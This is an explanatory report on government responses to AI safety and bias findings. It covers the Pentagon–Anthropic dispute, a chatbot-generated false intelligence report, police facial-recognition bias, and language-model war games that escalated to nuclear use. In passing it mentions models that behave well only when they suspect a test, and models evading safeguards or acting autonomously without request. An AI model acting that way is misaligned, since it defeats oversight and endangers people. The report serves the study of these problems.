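Hegseth still has a serious case for speed. He describes military AI as a race that a faster-learning rival could win. He wants to give operators models and collect their feedback within days, which may reveal problems that no laboratory test would. He also argues that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so staff with an old model may be using a worse one. CNAS's report that misbehaviour fell in some later models partly supports him. Waiting can also do harm, as it did when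 pilots died before the Air Force installed Auto GCAS.

But users can report only the faults they notice. An invented citation in a long report is easy to miss, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would give operators little reason to complain until it met a situation it took to be real. The memo also gives no estimate of either risk it compares. Its 30-day goal applies both to a chatbot that drafts budget documents and to one that helps choose targets, although the balance of risks probably differs between them.

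### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The Pentagon was already negotiating with Anthropic, a supplier that had reached a different conclusion about the risks. The company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other limits but kept these two.

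*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises emails in the court record between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

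That was a safety finding from the people who knew the model best, although the court's summary includes no failure rates that an outsider could check. The objection to surveillance was only partly technical. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict the company's founding values. Because Anthropic combined a technical claim with political and moral ones, the Pentagon could more easily treat the whole matter as a question of who was in charge.

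At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders, at a December meeting, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. Any military would object to that, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission.

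In a memo of 2 March, Michael added that a "hostile" Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Joel Thayer (2026) argued more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

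Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Ending the contract would therefore have settled who was in control, but the government went much further. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

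### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and won one case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the courts reached different results largely because the laws involved were different.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
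| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Retaliation for public criticism | A dispute over contract terms |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found no support for the fear of sabotage. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's actions also fitted poorly with its stated fear. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws.

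The appeals court accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges held that Anthropic was manipulating how the product worked when it trained Claude to refuse some tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that the company could alter a deployed model. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates.

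Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces contract terms the government dislikes. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

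Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two appeals judges at a hearing in May treated Claude's unpredictability as a point in the Pentagon's favour. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had given much the same reason for limiting Claude's use in autonomous warfare. If unpredictability makes Anthropic a supply risk, the same is true of the companies that replaced it.

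The appeals court's ruling remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. He listed many more limits than the two in the court record, and may have been describing terms that Anthropic had since offered to drop.

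The dispute gives other suppliers a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". There is no evidence that any of them has hidden a weakness. The penalty did not ruin Anthropic, which was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, but a smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts would have more to fear from a similar penalty.

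### A false report about a Chinese ship

While the lawsuits were under way, a chatbot's mistake nearly caused an international crisis. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

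Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account from CNN's sources, who said an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false". Armed troops were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it.

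The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If it is accurate, a human check caught the error, but only at the last moment. The format probably made the error harder to catch, because officers are used to trusting reports that look like this. Nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, so the case is evidence of unreliability and automation bias rather than misalignment.

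Another case from the same war is less clearly about AI. An American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Press reports said an AI targeting system had used outdated data about the site. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, an analyst had noted years earlier that the building was now a school, but the note was in software that nobody had connected to the main target database. A better model would probably have made the same mistake with the same data. The warning existed, as Hawley's did in 1992, but it had not reached anyone who had to act on it.

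On 21 September, three days after CNN's story, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both cases. They also criticised the January strategy for treating governance as an obstacle, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wanted professional standards that would keep AI errors out of circulated intelligence reports, especially any that might lead to an attack on a nuclear power. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) had already called the speed of adoption alarming.

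A letter from three members of the minority party cannot force the Pentagon to act, but their party will soon hold the majority. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### What the Pentagon and Congress have done about testing

The Pentagon has taken some steps towards better testing, and Congress has required others. There is little public evidence so far that these steps have changed which models troops use or how they use them.

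| Finding | First response | Adopted | Not adopted | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 800 potential flaws in medical chatbots, January 2025 | A promise to build test sets from the results | Nothing further on record | A public account of which flaws were fixed | None; the Pentagon ran the exercise itself |
| Misaligned behaviour in frontier models, published by early 2026 | The January 2026 strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" | No test specifically for misalignment on record | CNAS's proposals for separate testing | None on record |
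| Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, winter 2025–26 | Negotiations, then an ultimatum in February 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic's limit on this use | None |
| False report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Officials call off the boarding | Nothing further on record | The senators' proposed standards | None |

The medical exercise shows that the Pentagon can look for faults when it chooses to. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried to make three language models fail at summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice, and recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts they made or how serious the problems were, but staff who would use such tools were probably well placed to recognise a dangerous answer. A year later, the January strategy made quick access to new models a department-wide priority.

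In March 2026 the Pentagon also asked for a system to evaluate AI models, which suggests that it considered its existing tools inadequate. By then, its independent test office had lost about half its staff. A new system will help only if someone can hold back a model that does badly, and the 30-day target makes that harder.

In December 2025, before the strategy came out, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act required the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also required the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified networks. In March, CNAS was still advising officials on how to carry out these sections. The requirements matter because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. But the Pentagon has often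 created assessment frameworks and committees on paper without changing much else.

A newer proposal, a Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make suppliers report problems after the Pentagon has started using their models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with large AI contracts would have to disclose cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had asked for. They would have to report worrying behaviour within seven days of learning it was significant, and national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. Every 90 days they would have to confirm that their information was still accurate.

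Senate bill S. 5601 covers companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppliers would keep submitting reports as models changed, which addresses the problem of testing only once. The bill also treats misbehaving models as a security problem alongside spies and thieves, which may help it pass. The Pentagon already has offices that handle reports about insider threats, whereas a new office for misalignment would have to compete for staff and attention. The bill's weakness is that suppliers would be reporting on themselves and can report only what they detect.

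The senators introduced the bill on 29 September, and it has not become law. Congress usually passes such measures as part of the defence authorisation act, but it had not finished the 2027 act by mid-November. The parties were divided over total spending and the prospect of renewed military action against Iran.

On the day the senators introduced their bill, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal safety teams and outside auditors. On 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to put both in place by the end of the month. The six include Anthropic and four companies that have the Pentagon's new classified agreements: Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Outside audits could give the Pentagon evidence that does not come only from the companies selling the models, but it could still deploy a model that an auditor had criticised.

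## What did police, tax and benefits agencies do when tests found their systems biased?

Police forces, tax offices and benefits agencies use software to choose which people to look at more closely. If the software is biased, innocent people in some groups come under suspicion more often than innocent people in others. Researchers and inspectors found such biases in British police searches of custody photos, US tax audits and Swedish checks on parents' benefit claims. The US tax agency announced changes within eight months. British police raised a setting in their software but lowered it again within weeks, and the Swedish agency kept its model for years.

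### How a match threshold works

Britain's Police National Database contains about 19 million photos that police took of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, facial recognition software can compare it with these photos and score each one for similarity. The match threshold is the minimum score a photo needs to be listed as a possible match. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

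Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the software suggests a stranger, and fewer missed matches, in which the suspect's photo is in the database but scores too low to make the list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that measured both kinds of error in the algorithm police use, which is made by Cognitec. The table applies the measured rates to 2,000 imaginary searches, half of them for suspects whose photos are in the database.

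| Match threshold | Suspects found, out of 1,000 in the database | Suspects missed | False matches, out of 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 prevents 324 false matches but misses 24 more suspects. Raising it further to 0.90 prevents only two more false matches and misses another 55 suspects. The best setting therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It also depends on how many suspects are in the database. If only 200 of the 2,000 suspects were in it, a threshold of 0.70 would find nearly all of them but would also produce about 587 false matches, so most of the leads would be wrong.

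### What the laboratory tested

The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and some from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. Each volunteer had a custody-style portrait, and nearly all also had snapshots and selfies. The testers searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photos, split equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it.

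With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. It was therefore very good at finding people who were there. The trouble came when the right person was missing, because some strangers looked similar enough to score above the threshold. These false matches were much more common for some groups than for others:

| Group | False matches at 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 |
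|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Aged 42 and over | 15.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Press reports often mention that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio applies at a threshold of 0.80, where the rate for white women was so close to zero that a few more errors would have changed the ratio greatly. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but the software produced false matches in most searches for Black women. Raising the threshold can therefore make the groups look more unequal while protecting everyone better from false matches. The rate for Black women comes from about 60 volunteers, so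 the true figure at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The overall difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be chance.

A false match harms someone already in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search image. The two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory also calculated that if the people in the images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top matches at 0.70, although they made up only about 1% of the arrests in its figures. White men would still be the largest group among the wrong matches, because police search for them most often.

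At a very strict threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Crime victims might object to this difference if it made police less likely to identify some offenders.

Errors are probably more common in police searches than in the test, for two reasons. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well lit, whereas CCTV images often are not. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so it contains many more strangers who might resemble a suspect. The laboratory did not test how well officers reject false matches.

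### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office received the first results in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. It had some reason to expect a problem, because its own tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women and differences between ethnic groups, as Liberty Investigates reported. Police chiefs learned of the new results in September 2024, about six months after the Home Office did.

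The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's police forces, ordered the higher threshold quickly compared with the military cases, and no accident or scandal had forced it to act. But the share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. When forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now had little benefit, the council reversed the change, although its own documents record that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias".

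Sources date the reversal differently. Liberty Investigates places it in the month after the council's order. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, inspectors who later reviewed the episode found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both accounts could be right if the council made its decision in October and announced it in November. Home Office ministers first heard about the bias in October, so if the inspectors are right, ministers already knew about it when police went back to the more biased setting.

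The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads detectives lost. If only about 14% of the suspects were in the database, nearly all the lost matches would have been strangers, and the higher threshold would have saved officers a lot of wasted work. If far more of them were in the database, but in blurred images that scored poorly, the higher threshold would have hidden many real offenders. On the laboratory's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 hid only about one correct match in 40. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for real police images.

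Police could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many had led to the right person. There is no sign that they did this before reversing the change. Leads were easy to count, and forces noticed at once when the number fell. But a person whom police wrongly consider and then rule out will probably never hear about it, so nobody complains.

Forces were also under pressure to search more. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, the police inspectorate for England and Wales recommended in 2025 that forces use these searches more, and the chiefs' council welcomed the advice. Officers had run about 250,000 searches in 2024, more than ten times the 2019 total. A setting that made most searches return no results would have undermined this policy.

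### The case for the lower threshold

The police and Home Office mainly argue that a possible match is only a starting point. A trained operator looks at the suggested photos, and if one seems right, an investigating officer checks it again and must find other evidence before acting. In their view, a false match wastes some staff time, but a missed match could leave a violent offender free. The software can also help police identify missing or dead people, where a long list of candidates is better than none.

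The Home Office also points out that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The Home Office and the chiefs' council have refused to disclose the setting, but it is probably a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because the rate in the laboratory's test was 99.0% at 0.80 and higher below that. The differences between groups are large at those thresholds.

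Jones wrote in a later answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. This officer has to balance fairness against the "operational imperative to find true matches". Weighing the two is reasonable, but the people doing it benefit from more leads and do not have to publish the result or their reasons.

The argument depends on how carefully officers check, and research on human oversight gives reason to doubt that they will catch most errors. More direct evidence comes from the inspectorate's 2026 review of these searches, which found that experienced investigators mostly understood the need for other evidence, but some junior ones did not know that a match was only intelligence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial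 recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a separate Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match legally counts as evidence of identity, and nearly two-thirds could not remember any facial recognition training in the past year.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, which might reveal such mistakes. Only two had audited the correct number. Ten had audited more than they needed to, but 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor, which shows a decoupling between the rule and what many forces did.

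It is less clear how much harm the bias has done. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, agreed there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design". The inspectors later looked for wrongful arrests and could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. Because so few forces keep proper records, the inspectors' failure to find a case is only weak evidence that there were none.

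In at least one arrest, a false match got past both checks. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage of another man, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Big Brother Watch says he spent nine hours in custody. The match may have come from a different database, so the case is better evidence about officers' checks than about the national algorithm.

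Even the benefits that the lower threshold protected are hard to measure. The inspectors found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from these searches. London's Metropolitan Police, one of the few forces with useful numbers, identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, about a fifth of them (2,126) with software. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who obtained the figures, thinks they justify spending more on staff. They also suggest that facial recognition is worth having, but do not show how many of the software's identifications a higher threshold would have prevented.

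### What the regulator knew

The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after seeing the first results. That day it also opened a consultation on using facial recognition more widely. Biometric Update complained in *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025) that the results were buried in a "poorly-communicated information dump".

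The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a few days before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Asked about this, Home Office minister Hanson replied in *Biometrics* (2025) that the department had briefed the regulator before publication. Both statements are true, but the briefing came too late for the regulator to question a decision that police had made a year earlier.

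The Home Office announced that it had "acted on the findings" but did not mention the threshold. Days later, Liberty Investigates and *The Guardian* reported the reversal, using documents from the chiefs' council. Without those documents, outsiders would have known only that the government had commissioned a test, published the result and bought better software.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's main remedy is an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the laboratory tested it on similar photos and found settings that combine high accuracy with no significant differences between groups. If the algorithm gives similar results in real searches, police will face a smaller trade-off between fairness and leads, or none.

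The new system has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 ministers expected police to start testing it early in 2026. In late March 2026, Jones told Parliament that the trial would start "in the coming months" and that the government would spend £26 million on the national system. By November the Home Office was planning to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectorate wants the system in place by December 2027, more than three years after police chiefs learned of the bias. Campaigners say forces are still running the old algorithm at biased settings.

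Upgrading the software may have been a quicker option. The police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The company has an interest in saying so, and an upgrade would have needed its own independent test. But police could have kept the higher threshold, or used one between the two settings, while they waited. Instead, they reissued training and guidance that reminded officers to make checks they were already supposed to make.

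New software will not settle who chooses the threshold. The Home Office's summary treats any later changes as "operational policy" for police to decide. In *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to use the fair settings or could choose biased ones. If a force again complained about missing leads, the council could lower the new system's threshold too. A law the government is planning might prevent this. It would require police to show independent evidence that their technology does not discriminate, and would let a new regulator pause its use.

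### Black taxpayers and US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not ask people their race, and the software that helps it choose whom to audit does not use race. Even so, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The team included university researchers and US Treasury economists with access to confidential tax records. They estimated each person's race from their name and neighbourhood, which is partly why the result is a range.

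Much of the difference in audit rates came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to workers on low wages. The IRS mostly audits them by post, which is cheap. Even among claimants, it chose Black people more often than others. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit and found that the agency's goals were probably the cause. If it had looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers more often. The gap appeared when the simulated system was designed to avoid audits that found nothing wrong, or to look for wrongly claimed credits and ignore other unpaid tax.

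An agency's goal affects which tax returns it audits. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 50% chance of a $10,000 error. An agency that wants the fewest fruitless audits will choose the first, while one that wants to recover the most money will choose the second, which is worth $5,000 on average compared with $900. Larger errors often involve business income, which takes longer to check, so the second goal also requires more skilled staff.

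The researchers published their results in January 2023. In May the new IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's own early work supported the finding. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming the earned income credit and several other credits. He also promised to test changes to how the agency selected returns, but did not yet commit it to a permanent new method.

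The IRS announced the change only eight months after the study was published, but it had unusual advantages. Congress had approved about $80 billion in extra funding for the agency the year before, and its leaders had already promised to concentrate on wealthy taxpayers, which fit with auditing fewer low-paid workers. Senators were also pressing Werfel for an answer. The change involved a trade-off, because the agency also has to limit wrong payments of the credit, which are common. Outsiders can't easily check whether the racial gap has narrowed, since they would need the same confidential records to repeat the study.

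### Swedish checks on parents' benefit claims

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score claims for risk, and its investigators examined those with high scores. In 2018 another government body, the Social Insurance Inspectorate, reviewed the model in *Profilering som urvalsmetod för riktade kontroller* and concluded that it did not treat claimants equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model.

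In November 2024 two news organisations, Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet*, published an analysis of data from the inspectorate. The data covered both claims the model had selected and claims the agency had picked at random, so the reporters could see whom the model singled out. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a university degree more often than others. Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using it.

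The agency maintained that its system was lawful and that a person decided every case. It would not explain in detail how the model worked because this could help people cheat. That concern is fair for any fraud check, but an agency can publish error rates for different groups without helping fraudsters much. Sweden's data protection authority later opened an inquiry, and the agency reportedly stopped using the model in 2025, about seven years after the inspectorate's report.

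### Publicity, ownership and cost

| | British police | US tax agency | Swedish benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of finding | March 2024; police chiefs told in September | January 2023 | 2018 |
| First response | Higher threshold, autumn 2024 | Confirmation to senators, May 2023 | Disputed the analysis |
| Adopted | Reissued guidance; a new algorithm, due in 2027 | Fewer postal audits of people claiming credits; tests of new selection methods | Reportedly ended use of the model in 2025 |
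| Not adopted | The higher threshold, reversed within weeks | A permanent new method, as of September 2023 | Any known change before 2025 |
| Trigger | The warning itself for the threshold; none clear for the new algorithm | Publication and questions from senators | Press reports and a regulator's inquiry |
| Who commissioned or produced the finding | The Home Office, which supplies the system | University and Treasury researchers | A separate government inspectorate |
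| Public at the time? | No, for about 21 months | Yes | Yes |
| Cost on the agency's own measure | Three-quarters fewer searches with a possible match | More difficult audits, but possibly more tax recovered | Probably fewer wrong claims found per check |

Publicity alone does not explain how the agencies responded. The Swedish finding was public for six years before journalists made it a national story, and the agency did not have to give up its system during that time. The British finding was secret, yet police acted on it within weeks. Secrecy mattered more when the council reversed that change by lowering the threshold, because nobody outside government could object.

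The British government had asked for the test itself, but that did not help much either. In her first answer on the subject, *Police* (Jones, 2025), Jones explained that the Home Office commissioned it as the system's provider, so that forces could check they were meeting their legal equality duties. The finding belonged to the department, but the burden of acting on it would fall on the forces. The US researchers had no authority over the IRS, but their result fitted a change its leaders already wanted to make.

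The explanation that best fits the three outcomes is how much each fix would set the agency back by its own measure of success. British police lost most of their possible matches under the fix and dropped it. The IRS could present its fix as a better use of auditors' time. The Swedish agency, which held out longest, would have had to give up a tool for catching wrong claims and get nothing in return. But three cases are too few to separate this factor from other differences, such as the extra money in the United States or the senators' questions.

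The agencies could also have changed what they measured. An audit that finds a small error counts as a success if the agency tracks audits that find nothing, but as a poor use of time if it tracks money recovered. A search that returns five wrong matches counts as a lead if police track possible matches, but as a failure if they track correct identifications. Had police tracked correct identifications, the higher threshold might have seemed a much smaller loss. The inspectorate has asked the chiefs' council to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces should collect on these searches, which could let police check this.

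## When is an agency right to resist a safety finding?

An agency can have good grounds for resisting a safety finding. The finding may not hold outside the laboratory, acting on it may do more harm than ignoring it, or existing practice may be safer than its replacement, though an agency can also use any of these reasons as an excuse. British police may have been right to object when a fairer match threshold removed three-quarters of their possible matches, but nobody seems to have checked how many of those matches were correct.

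### Language models in war games

It is hardest to know whether a finding holds in the field when nobody can run a field test, as with nuclear war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which five language models ran imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn the model chose from 27 actions for each country, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that the situation was simulated. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

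They scored each action by its severity, *x*, on a scale from 1 to 6:

score = 2^x − 4

On the escalation scale, peace talks scored −2, military posturing 4 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at first, and none clearly tended to de-escalate later. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose output once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

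The average score is a poor guide to which model was most dangerous. In the scenario without an incident, Llama 2 launched both conventional and nuclear attacks but averaged only 4.44, while GPT-4 took no violent action and averaged 9.78. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, so its milder moves added up. An official who chose the model with the lower score would have chosen Llama 2.

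Those models are long obsolete, but tests of later ones have not removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model announced an action and then secretly chose its real one, so it could bluff. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

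All-out nuclear war was rarer than the headlines suggested. It happened in three games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. Every game also produced a winner, which may have led the models to treat any concession as a defeat.

The largest recent study uses real countries. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise nuclear-armed states in 76 crises. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

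The models' inconsistency may matter more to a military user than these averages. The researchers asked each model each question five times, with the options in random order. The five answers were identical for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Five runs are also too few to show that a model reliably avoids nuclear options on any one question. If it avoids them in all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would choose them is still about 45%.

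Variation in models' answers is not always a fault. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in 10% when advising the United States, and countries do have different nuclear policies. Differences caused by the language of the question are harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 experiment, gave nine models a scenario in which a country had to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack on a rival that could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

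### Would the military use a model this way?

Critics object that no sensible military would let an ordinary commercial model run a country without guidance. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 war game to see how much a little guidance would help. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with less safety training than most. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48%.

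No nuclear attacks occurred in the ten runs with the de-escalation instruction. But the published averages imply only about six attacks across the ten original runs, so this is weak evidence that the problem was solved. Tension still rose over the two weeks, though less than before. The researchers also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well.

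Their result is also a reason for caution, because if fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, other words might raise it. Jensen and colleagues found that three of their eight models recommended nuclear options more often when the question referred to a nuclear strike and a threat to the country's survival. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. Officers in a real crisis might well word their questions similarly.

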